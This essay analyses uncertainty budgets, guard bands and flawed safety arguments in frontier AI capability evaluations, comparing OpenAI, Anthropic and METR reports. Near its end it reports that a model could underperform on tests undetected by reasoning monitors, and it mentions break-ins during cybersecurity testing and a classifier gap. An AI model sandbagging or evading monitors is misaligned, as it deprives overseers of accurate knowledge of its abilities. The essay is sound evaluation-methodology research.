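A guard band can be calculated only if the threshold and the measurement are on the same scale. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold is defined only in words, so nobody can say how many points separate it from the numerical cutoffs on automated tests, like the two that Claude Mythos 5.1 passed. Those cutoffs can still serve as early warnings. OpenAI's Critical threshold in cybersecurity has the same problem.

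### The chance that an argument is wrong

When a threshold exists only in words, the developer relies on an argument that connects the test results to the danger. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a risk estimate based on an argument is valid only if the argument is sound. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the event that the argument is sound. Then

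P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) P(not *A*).

Suppose a safety case gives a 0.1% risk of a serious incident. If there is a 5% chance that its argument is flawed, and the risk in that case is 10%, the total risk is 0.001 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.00595, or about 0.6%. The possibility of a flawed argument accounts for about five sixths of this. Safeguards that cut the 0.1% risk to zero would lower the total only to 0.5%, unless they also reduced the risk when the argument is flawed.

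| Chance that the argument is flawed | Risk if it is flawed | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 0.1% |
| 1% | 10% | 0.2% |
| 5% | 1% | 0.15% |
| 5% | 10% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 10% | 1.1% |
| 5% | 100% | 5.1% |

Ord and colleagues divide the possible flaws into three groups: an inadequate theory, an inadequate model of the particular case, and a mistake in the calculation. In an AI safety case, the theory might be that a low score indicates low ability, and the model might be that the test tasks resemble a real attack. METR's regularization mistake was a calculation error. If the theory has a 2% chance of being inadequate, the model has a 2% chance of being inadequate even when the theory is right, and the calculation has a 1% chance of being wrong, the probability that the argument is sound is 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.99 ≈ 0.951. That leaves about a 5% chance that the argument is flawed, as in the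 example.

Error rates in other fields give a rough idea of how often arguments fail. One analysis of biomedical papers estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of them if all received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Ord and colleagues treat this as a lower bound because many serious flaws never lead to a retraction. Hospital staff get about 1% to 2% of doses wrong, even though they have every reason to be careful. In a sample of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying. None of these rates directly measures how often safety arguments fail, but they make a failure rate far below 1% hard to defend for a new kind of argument.

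Physicists have made such mistakes even when much was at stake. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had neglected the contribution of one form of lithium. Later, a safety analysis for a particle collider at Brookhaven put the risk of a disaster involving an exotic form of matter below two in a billion per year. If each of the roughly 30 steps in the analysis had a one in 10,000 chance of an error, the chance of at least one error was about 0.3%, more than a million times the stated risk. The collider had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom found a real flaw. The analysis had used the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but nobody would be there to observe a destroyed Earth. Their corrected estimate was even lower than the original, so the analysis had reached a true conclusion despite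 the flaw.

When the stated risk is very small, doubt about the argument behind it is more likely to raise the estimate than lower it, because almost any other value is higher. In the AI example, the total rises if the risk if the argument fails is above 0.1%. For middling probabilities, doubt could lower the estimate as easily as raise it.

A second argument helps if it doesn't fail for the same reasons as the first. Physicists at CERN gave several reasons why the Large Hadron Collider could not produce a dangerous black hole: such black holes should evaporate; if they did not, they should keep an electric charge that would let ordinary stars stop them easily; and dense stars that should have captured naturally produced ones still exist. In the AI example, suppose the developer also argues that its safeguards would stop misuse even if the model were capable of it. If this argument also has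 a 5% chance of failing, and the failures are independent, both fail 0.25% of the time. If the second fails half the time when the first does, both fail 2.5% of the time. Provided that one sound argument is enough to keep the risk at 0.1%, the total risk is about 0.12% in the first case and 0.35% in the second.

### Why 95% confidence is too little for a very small risk

The least certain number in the formula is the risk if the argument fails. Ord and colleagues admit that for the Large Hadron Collider few people would claim to know it. Researchers in software reliability avoid having to estimate it by assuming the worst. Suppose an assessor is confident to a degree 1 − *x* that a system's chance of failing in a single use is no more than *y*. Nothing is known about the remaining probability *x*, so the worst case is that the system then always fails. The chance of a failure in the next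 use is therefore at most

*x* + (1 − *x*)*y*.

The conservative Bayesian bound assumes that the system is certain to fail if the safety claim is wrong. If an assessor is 95% confident that the failure probability is at most one in 10,000, the bound is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0001, or 5.01%. A stronger claim held with the same confidence hardly helps, because the bound is still 5% even if the claimed failure probability is zero. To support a failure probability of 0.1%, the assessor must be at least 99.9% confident, however strong the claim.

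Assuming certain failure is usually too pessimistic, and experience can rule it out. If an assessor is 95% confident that a system cannot fail at all, and it then works 1,000 times without a failure, the worst-case probability that it fails on the next use falls from 5% to about 0.002%, because a system that failed often would almost certainly have failed by then. This holds only if the next use is like the previous 1,000. Attackers change their methods and developers replace their models, so a good record in ordinary use provides much less evidence about a rare, deliberate attack.

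### Confidence in AI safety cases

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to quantify confidence in a draft argument that an AI model lacks the ability to cause serious cyber harm. They used Assurance 2.0, a method from safety engineering that first checks the logic of an argument and then estimates how likely its parts are to be true. Their example is the branch of the argument that if criminals used the model for a new kind of attack, the developer would notice and take the model offline within seven days. This requires the monitoring to work, the staff to revise the safety case in time, and the executives to switch the model off.

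The branch has seven components. Each of the three claims needs evidence and a reason to think that evidence relevant, and one further claim connects all three to the conclusion. If the components are independent and each has a probability *p* of being true, the whole branch holds with probability *p*⁷. A more cautious method adds up the doubts about the components, which gives a probability of at least 7*p* − 6 even if they depend on one another. Both methods require a *p* of about 99.3% for 95% confidence in the branch. With illustrative values of 60%, 90% and 80% for the evidence behind the three main claims, and further doubts about the rest, confidence in the branch was 20% by the first method and zero by the second.

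A full safety case has many such branches, and Barrett and colleagues expect high confidence to be even harder to reach there. Some of the difficulty arises because their structure requires every component to hold. If the same hidden fault threatens several components, they tend to fail together, and the chance that all of them hold is higher than *p*⁷. But when a safety case offers alternative arguments for one conclusion, a shared fault reduces the benefit of having more than one. Developers should therefore look hardest for shared faults where they count a second argument as a backup.

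To estimate the probabilities, the team simulated a panel of experts with 50 copies of a small language model, GPT-4o-mini, playing 40 different roles. The copies gave estimates, saw a summary of the others' answers and revised their own, for up to five rounds. The team tested the method on 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose answers were already known. The method's forecasts were less extreme than those of the site's human users. They also seemed more likely to be wrong when the copies disagreed, although the evidence was borderline (*p* = 0.053).

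A simulated panel's estimates are easier to reproduce than those of a few employees. But copies of one model have the same training and probably many of the same blind spots, like AI graders from a single model family. Accuracy on questions that can be checked within months is also weak evidence of good judgment about events that have never happened. Barrett and colleagues compare confidence in a safety case to a weather forecaster's record of being right 19 times out of 20, but no similar record exists for AI safety cases.

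They also describe a problem that better estimates would not solve. A developer cannot test a model for kinds of attack that nobody has imagined, so the safety case relies on monitoring after release. But nobody can be sure that monitoring will detect such attacks, and the remaining risk is hard to estimate for the same reason. The team suggests relying more on resilience, meaning the ability to limit harm and recover from it. They still recommend the exercise because looking for doubts improves the argument, even if the final number is unreliable.

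Test results are also a poor source for the probabilities. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, which reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, found that 79% rely mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates. Some benchmarks present such a rate as the probability of unsafe behaviour, though it applies only to the prompts in the test. The review calculated that two systems with similar scores can differ about tenfold in risk after accounting for how often people make such requests in real use. Only 36 of the benchmarks distinguished between more and less serious harm, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for their scale.

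### How much margin is worth its cost

A wider guard band stops more dangerous models but also holds up more harmless ones. The next table compares the two guard bands at the 85% threshold. It covers a model exactly at the threshold and one with a true pass rate of 70%, each with a real standard uncertainty of 4 or 8 points.

| Acceptance limit | Real uncertainty (points) | Model at 85% is wrongly accepted | Model at 70% is wrongly held up |
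|---|---|---|---|
| 77% | 4 | 2.3% | 4% |
| 77% | 8 | 16% | 19% |
| 69% | 4 | 0.003% | 60% |
| 69% | 8 | 2.3% | 55% |

Doubling the uncertainty raises the chance of a false alarm for the weaker model from 4% to 60% if the original budget was right. But if that budget left out as much error as the record of other sciences suggests, keeping the narrow guard band raises the chance of accepting the dangerous model from 2.3% to 16%.

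The right choice depends on the cost of each mistake. Let *p* be the chance that the model is over the threshold, *H* the cost of releasing it if it is, and *D* the cost of holding it up if it isn't. Releasing the model makes sense if *pH* is less than (1 − *p*)*D*, or

*p* < *D*/(*D* + *H*).

The usual guard band, with its maximum risk of 2.3%, is therefore right if a wrong release is about 43 times as bad as a false alarm. For the model that scored 75%, the original budget gives a *p* of 0.6%, and the developer should release it unless a wrong release is more than about 160 times as bad. With the doubled uncertainty, *p* is 11% and the break-even ratio falls to about 8. Few people would consider helping someone build a biological weapon only eight times as bad as delaying a product, so few would support releasing the model.

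These calculations treat the test score as the only evidence. JCGM notes that a factory makes few wrong decisions if most of its products are far from the limit. AI developers can't rely on this for long, because new models tend to be more capable than old ones, and a developer with a fixed threshold will eventually test a model close to it.

But false alarms also do harm. Song and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which early precautions may prove unnecessary or ineffective, while waiting for clear evidence may leave society unprepared or make it too late to act. Delaying a model also withholds the good it would have done, including helping to defend against attacks.

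Some critics argue that anyone who takes small probabilities of disaster seriously would have to prohibit almost everything. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. Those probabilities are disputed, but the objection hardly applies to a guard band, because the chance at issue in the example is 11%. Ord and colleagues answer a similar objection about dropping a pencil. There is no plausible way for dropping it to destroy the world, so not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel. They also apply their formula to their own paper. If a report puts a risk at one in a billion and their method raises it to one in a million, even someone who thinks the method has a 90% chance of being wrong should settle on about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's figure.

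Developers can reduce the harm from both mistakes by measuring more precisely. Song and colleagues expect better measurement to reduce the need for large margins. In the template budget, averaging over four independently written prompts instead of one would halve the entry for prompt wording and reduce the total from 4.0 to 3.2 points. With a doubled uncertainty and a coverage factor of 2, each point removed from the total narrows the guard band by 4 points, so the acceptance limit would rise from 69% to about 72%.

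A developer can also respond more mildly to a score inside the guard band than to one above the threshold, by adding safeguards, restricting access to known customers or paying for more tests. These responses cost less than withholding the model, and the lower *D* is, the wider the guard band the formula justifies. The three developers who added safeguards against biological misuse as a precaution responded this way and could still release their models.

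## How published evaluation reports compare with an uncertainty budget

When developers release a new model, they usually publish a system card, a long document that describes their tests and conclusions. No developer presents its card as an uncertainty budget, but readers can check how much of one it contains. The table lists eight questions for this check. The first five follow what JCGM expects of a full measurement report, and the other three concern elicitation, repeat measurements and guard bands.

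The three publications are OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.1, and METR's time-horizon page, read together with its March list of uncertainties. They do not cover the whole field, which also includes Google, Chinese developers and government institutes.

| Question | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 | METR, time horizons |
|---|---|---|---|
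| Is the measurand defined? | Partly: exact for each test, but the cyber threshold refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems" | Partly: a 0 to 4 scale for expert ratings, but CB-2 is defined only in words | Yes: the task length at which predicted success is 50% |
| Are sources of error listed? | Partly: at least seven, in different places | Partly: for example, "refusal-based underperformance" | Yes: one list |
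| Do they have sizes? | Partly: refusals, 4 to 27 points | Partly: a software update moved two virology scores by 0.03 and 0.04 | Mostly: for example, about 30% for noisy task lengths |
| Are there intervals, with their coverage explained? | Partly: 95% intervals for jailbreak tests, none in the text for biology scores | Partly: bootstrap intervals for automated tests, individual ratings from experts | Yes: 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, from resampling tasks and attempts |
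| Are known biases corrected? | Partly: refusals yes, exposure to old vulnerabilities no | Partly: some tests used a model without safeguards, which still refused occasionally | Partly: the fitting mistake yes, human times that "likely overestimate" no |
| Is there an allowance for missed capability? | Partly: "a lower bound on potential capabilities", without a figure | Partly: testers had web search and research tools | Partly: a check that the model had enough tokens |
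| Is there an independent repeat? | Yes for one virology test: 57.8% against OpenAI's 55.8% | Partly: outside testers contributed, but most tests were in-house | Partly: METR's own re-estimates of January 2026 |
| Is there a stated margin to the threshold? | Partly: numerical thresholds for several tests, but no required distance | No: only words such as "not close to substituting" | Yes in its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max: 20 hours against a projection of 13.4 |

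METR comes closest to a full budget, but its task is easier because it follows one quantity across many models. OpenAI and Anthropic each run dozens of tests and must reach several verdicts before a release. The two developers' reports most often meet the requirements of a budget only partly. The reports describe many errors, but readers have to collect them from different chapters and guess how large they are.

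### Named errors without sizes

OpenAI's card has enough information to start an uncertainty budget for its dangerous-capability tests. The next table lists seven errors that OpenAI describes, along with their directions, which are partly inferred from its descriptions.

| Source of error | Where | Likely effect on the score | OpenAI's response | Size given in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Biology questions | Lowers it | Counts them as successes | 4 to 27 points |
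| Incomplete elicitation | All tests | Lowers it | Tried several methods | None |
| Familiarity with old vulnerabilities | ExploitBench | Raises it | Built a newer test | None |
| A clue in a variable's name | Protein binding | Raises it | Retired the test | None |
| An inaccurate public grader | SEC-Bench Pro | Probably lowers it | Added a second check by an AI agent | None |
| Unsolvable problems | OPQA, an older research test | Lowers it | Dropped the test | None |
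| Another model's predictions used as the right answers | DNA design | Either | Retired the test | None |

The protein-binding test shows why it helps to compare a score with random guessing before calculating an interval. For each problem, the model saw five candidate proteins but wasn't told that exactly one bound to the target. Astra scored 0.0%, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6%. Someone who knew there was one right answer would get about 20% by guessing. Astra's score was therefore more likely due to how the test asked the question than to ignorance about proteins. OpenAI read the transcripts and found that some earlier versions of the model had worked out the number of right answers from a variable whose name included "single_true".

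Reading transcripts exposed an error in the other direction on ExploitBench, which asks models to turn known browser vulnerabilities into working attacks. Astra scored 100%, but in one task it failed with the vulnerability it had been given and succeeded with a different one it recalled. OpenAI warned that the score might be inflated and built a second version from vulnerabilities disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on that version. The second version is more useful than a rough correction for contamination because it tests Astra where this error can hardly occur.

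OpenAI found at least one other error only after publishing the card on September 3. On September 22, it changed Astra's HealthBench scores because it had misconfigured the test. No interval published with the card could have allowed for that mistake.

### Refusals and expert baselines

OpenAI treats refusals more carefully than any other error. It uses four tests to judge whether a model has reached its High threshold, which means the model could give novices meaningful help with known biological threats. Astra refused many of the questions, so OpenAI reports each score twice, once as measured and once with every refusal counted as a success. Each test also has its own threshold, based on human experts' answers. On the tacit-knowledge test, this is the score that the experts' most common answers would get, and on the other three it is the score that about 80% of experts fall below.

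| Test | Questions | Score | Score with refusals as successes | Threshold | Experts tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% | 36 |
| Published laboratory protocols | 108 | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% | 19 |
| Tacit knowledge | 60 | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% | Number not given |
| Unpublished laboratory protocols | 156 | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% | 12 |

On the tacit-knowledge test, whether Astra reaches the threshold depends on how refusals are counted. The two scores imply that Astra answered 38 of the 60 questions correctly and refused 16. If nothing is known about the refused questions, the GUM's midpoint correction gives 76.7%, just below the threshold, with a standard uncertainty of 7.7 points. If Astra would have done as well on the refused questions as on the 44 it answered, its score would be 86%, above the threshold. OpenAI used the highest possible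 value, 90%. Metrologists dislike such "safe" figures, but this one suits a test where missing a dangerous capability is the worse mistake. Because OpenAI published both scores, readers can recalculate with a different assumption.

The card's text gives no sampling error for these scores. Astra stayed below the threshold only on the published protocols, where its adjusted score of 45.4% has a standard error of about 4.8 points if each question counts as one attempt. The 95% interval of 36% to 55% includes the 54% threshold. A guard band of two standard errors would require a score of 44.4% or less. This doesn't affect the verdict, since OpenAI treats Astra as High anyway, but the result would not be enough for a developer that needed this test to show safety.

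The thresholds have sampling errors too. Suppose *n* experts are a random sample from a larger population, and OpenAI sets the threshold at the score that 80% of them fall below. The share of the population below that score has a standard error of roughly √(0.8 × 0.2/*n*). That is 7 percentage points for 36 experts, 9 for 19 and 12 for 12. With 12 experts, there is a 7% chance (0.8¹²) that even the best of them scores below the population's true 80th percentile. A full budget for the comparison would therefore include the sampling error in the threshold as well as the uncertainty in the model's score.

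The virology test also allows a rare comparison between two teams. SecureBio, the nonprofit that wrote the questions, tested a pre-release version of Astra and got 57.8% after excluding questions the model refused to answer. Excluding refusals from OpenAI's result also gives about 60%. Random variation in the model's answers could easily explain the 2.4-point gap. The agreement is good evidence that both teams ran the test correctly, but any fault in the questions would affect both scores.

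### How developers justify "below the threshold"

OpenAI's Critical threshold for biology concerns help for experts who want to create a new threat. Astra fell short of it on all four current tests. For three of them, OpenAI gives results for the release version and a version trained not to refuse. The scores were 0.40 and 0.35 on predicting how mutations change a protein, against a threshold of 0.60, and 0.42 and 0.45 on predicting which cells certain bat viruses can enter, against 0.75. On the third, where lower is better, they were 13.13 and 12.58, against 9.40. On each of these three tests, the better score misses the threshold by at least four times the difference between the two versions, so ordinary scatter in the scores is unlikely to hide a breach.

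The thresholds are the weaker part. OpenAI writes for each of these three tests that setting a threshold "is difficult", and it calls its approach preliminary. It relied on internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts. If those experts disagreed widely, the spread of their answers may be the largest entry in the budget. The text doesn't give that spread, although OpenAI could publish it without revealing anything about the tests.

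The verdict on AI self-improvement is harder to check because the text doesn't state the threshold. One of the main tests consists of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research, which took experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra solved 32 of them (78.05%), which OpenAI describes as below its indicative threshold for High. With 41 tasks, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 63% to 88%. The standard error is 6.5 points, so with a guard band of two standard errors, Astra would count as below the threshold only if the threshold were at least 91%. Doubling the guard band, as the record of other sciences suggests, would raise this to 104%. Since no threshold can exceed 100%, this test could not then show that a model with this score is below the threshold, and OpenAI would need more bugs or other evidence. OpenAI also ran four other tests of research ability, but its argument would be clearer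 if it explained how much each contributed.

Anthropic's comparable verdict depends on how much AI speeds up the company's own work. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 was below its threshold for automated research because the company had not seen a sustained doubling in its pace of progress that it could attribute to AI, and because the model was not close to replacing its researchers, especially senior ones. A model can cross the threshold either by fully automating research or by otherwise accelerating it dramatically, so both reasons have to hold. Strong evidence that the model is not close to replacing researchers doesn't make up for doubt about how much AI has sped up progress.

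That doubt grew in November, when Anthropic again decided that its new model, Mythos 5.2, did not reach the threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) objected to this decision, citing a METR report from a few days earlier. METR estimated that AI was accelerating research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3.

If METR and Anthropic mean the same thing by acceleration, the estimate of 1.9 is only 5% below the limit of 2. If the factor of 3 is the top of a 95% interval, the standard uncertainty on a logarithmic scale is ln(3/1.9)/1.96 = 0.23, and the chance that the true factor exceeds 2 is about 40%. A guard band as wide as the upper half of this interval would require an estimate of no more than 2/(3/1.9), or about 1.3. Anthropic could reasonably argue that faster research work does not speed up progress by the same factor, because experiments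 also need computing power. If so, it should publish its own estimate of progress, with an interval, because a reader can't tell whether "we do not observe" a doubling means a factor of 1.2 or 1.9.

The CB-2 verdict, on new chemical and biological weapons, relies mainly on human judgment. Experts rated the model from 0 to 4, where 3 means it is comparable to a knowledgeable specialist and 4 to a world-leading one. The biology experts' median rating was 2. Two chemistry experts considered the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, which corresponds to a 3, while a third gave it a 0.

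For the three chemistry ratings, the average is 2 and the standard error is 1.0. With so few ratings the coverage factor is 4.3, so a 95% interval would be wider than the scale. Instead of relying on the average, Anthropic notes that no expert has yet rated any model at the level of a world-leading expert (a 4). That is a sensible test, but three chemists are too few to make it conclusive. If each chemist drawn from the same pool had a 63% chance of giving a 4, there would still be a 5% chance that none of the three did. The biology ratings and the experts' written criticisms add evidence, but many participants used the same earlier version of the model, so their assessments share any error that came with it.

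Mowshowitz agrees with the CB-2 verdict for Mythos 5.2 but asks what higher number would have changed it. In one exercise with that model, graders estimated that teams without it would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the work, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, but no team's plan scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. A reader might find the time estimate alarming but the feasibility scores reassuring, and without a rule fixed in advance, Anthropic could decide which to give more weight after seeing the results.

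### When evaluators disagree about a dangerous model

In cybersecurity, by contrast, OpenAI judged that Astra had crossed the Critical threshold. Its experts set Astra to work on a widely used browser and an operating-system kernel, and supervised it without giving it ideas. Astra could run up to 64 copies of itself as assistants. After 29 hours it broke into a version of the browser that turned out to lack some protections, and after another 12 hours it broke into the official release. Within 12 hours it also found a way to gain higher privileges on the operating system.

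Irregular, the outside security company, tested Astra on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, it solved none of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The two teams may define "hardened" differently, and they probably gave the model different amounts of time and help. If Irregular's test had been the only one, the case for the Critical threshold would have been much weaker.

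A single team's interval would not reveal this kind of disagreement. OpenAI followed the result that showed more capability, which is the right choice for a claim about what a model can do at its best. The threshold requires attacks on "many" systems and only two attacks succeeded, so the company also erred on the side of caution. To show that a model is below the threshold, a developer would need to explain why a more determined team would not have succeeded.

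### Verdicts that later changed

In its July 24 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic said it had assessed Claude Fable 5 as posing "very low alignment risk", meaning risk of harm from the model's own misaligned actions. Six days later, it disclosed the first three break-ins during its cybersecurity tests (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). In mid-August, it rated misalignment risk "low" in its new Risk Report, which covers all its models.

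A second rating changed because of an error in the safeguards. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, Anthropic disclosed that its classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests, had a gap that went unnoticed for eleven months. Anthropic then revised its earlier rating for known chemical and biological weapons. The commentary counts two increases among four ratings, and neither rating rose above "low".

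Verbal ratings have no coverage probability, so no one can calculate a surprise index from these two changes. The changes could still be the start of a useful record. If a developer listed every rating it has given, along with later revisions and their causes, readers could learn how often a "very low" rating is unchanged six months later. They would have to separate revisions that corrected earlier mistakes from those made because models had become more capable.

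Changes to the thresholds make such a record harder to keep. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons once covered AI that could "significantly help" threat actors and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. According to the article, the August Risk Report says that the company's models may provide significant uplift to relevant threat actors but do not meet the new threshold.

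The new wording is more specific, which helps evaluators decide what to test. But it also changes the limit, so "below the threshold" in August doesn't mean what it meant under the old rule. A factory that raised its permitted error would have to tell customers which earlier products had passed under the stricter limit. Similarly, a developer could give its verdict under both wordings for the first few models after a change.

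### What guidance asks reports to include

There is no firm figure for how often evaluation reports omit uncertainty intervals. Keller and colleagues observe that some benchmark results are presented without error bars and that many comparisons between models ignore uncertainty. They also write that reports often lack the details needed to judge whether a measurement is valid. Their post gives no sample or percentages, so it is evidence that these problems exist, but not of how common they are.

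Guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science covers much of the checklist's first half. Under this guidance, evaluators should define precisely what they measure, state what they exclude, and explain why the chosen tasks represent the capability they care about. They should also check AI graders against human judgments on a representative sample, use several attempts per question, and, where possible, calculate in advance how many questions they need.

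On uncertainty, the network mainly asks evaluators to report standard errors, confidence intervals or credible intervals (the Bayesian equivalent of confidence intervals). It doesn't ask for a table of error sources, a statement of what an interval leaves out or a combined total. An evaluator could therefore meet the request by printing the usual standard error beside each score. For the 400-task test in the template budget, that would cover only half of the known uncertainty.

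The network built on NIST AI 800-2, a draft guide from the US standards institute, and refers readers to it for more detail on defining the measurand, choosing benchmarks and writing test software. It also adopts the guide's principles that tests should allow fair comparisons, resemble real use as far as practical, and limit costs. These principles can conflict. For example, giving every model the same prompt makes scores easier to compare, but it may hide the ability of a model that needs a different prompt.

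The larger gap is in the scope of the network's document, which covers automated tests of language models but not the interpretation of results. It also excludes expert assessments, studies of how much a model helps people, and most questions specific to agents, for which it refers readers to other documents. Anthropic's CB-2 verdict relies heavily on experts and OpenAI's Critical verdict relies heavily on agents, so the guidance gives evaluators little help with the evidence most important to these verdicts.

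The network considers preregistration good practice, which means agreeing on the research plan before collecting data. This would help with any kind of evidence. The network even suggests that evaluators review draft reports of the results before they get access to the model. A developer could use such a draft to specify which combination of scores and expert ratings would count as crossing a threshold, answering Mowshowitz's question before the test began.

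### The case for the reports as they are

Evaluators have much less time than the physicists who measured the constants. METR's roughly 1,000 runs should take about a day, but the whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks because software breaks, tasks need repair and people have to review suspected cheating. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on November 9, about two months after the card for Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

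Some of the missing evidence also exists in private. When METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February Risk Report, it had five passages that the public version leaves out, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions (*Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*). Publishing every task and transcript could help attackers or let developers train on the tests, but an outside reviewer can check a private budget if someone asks for a review. The Next Web notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can now demand an outside audit of the Risk Reports but has not done so.

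Written limitations can provide some of the information in an uncertainty budget, such as the likely direction of an error. OpenAI warns that more training or better tools might bring out more ability, and Anthropic notes that the version its testers used occasionally refused or underperformed. From either statement, readers can infer that the results probably understate what the model can do. When no one can yet measure an error, describing it honestly is better than inventing a figure. Verbal descriptions are less useful when several errors act together, because a reader can't add "occasionally" to "modestly" and compare the total with a threshold.

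Developers can also fairly object that an uncertainty budget describes one number, whereas they base their verdicts on benchmarks, expert opinion, outside tests and experience with earlier models. If these sources fail for different reasons, a conclusion they all support can be stronger than any single interval suggests. Developers would make this case better if the cards showed which sources share a weakness, such as reliance on the same early version of the model or the same unrealistic test environment.

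### Gaps that developers could close now

Developers could report most of the missing statistics without new experiments, because they already have the result for each question. They can give an interval for every score and state which sources of uncertainty it includes. For the debugging test, OpenAI could write that Astra solved 32 of 41 bugs, or 78%, with a 95% interval of 63% to 88% that includes only the uncertainty from the choice of bugs. It could also give the threshold and explain how it was set.

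Collecting all the known errors in one table would take a little more work. Each entry needs a direction, a rough size and a basis for that size, even if it is only a range the evaluators consider plausible. Where they can't defend any range, they can write "no figure", as the template budget does for training on test items, so that readers know the total is incomplete. Developers could also keep a public list of corrections to old scores and verdicts, as OpenAI's change log and METR's update log already do in part.

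Other gaps need research because evaluators still cannot state a numerical margin to a threshold defined in words, such as CB-2, or quantify contamination or the difference between tests and real use.

Deliberate underperformance may be the hardest of these problems. OpenAI found that Astra, when instructed to do badly on a test, could do so undetected by the monitors that read its reasoning. This doesn't show that Astra held back in the dangerous-capability tests, and OpenAI's other results suggest that it breaks rules less often than its predecessor. But finding no sign of underperformance in its reasoning is now weaker evidence that its scores reflect its full ability. OpenAI has no established method for expressing that doubt in score points.
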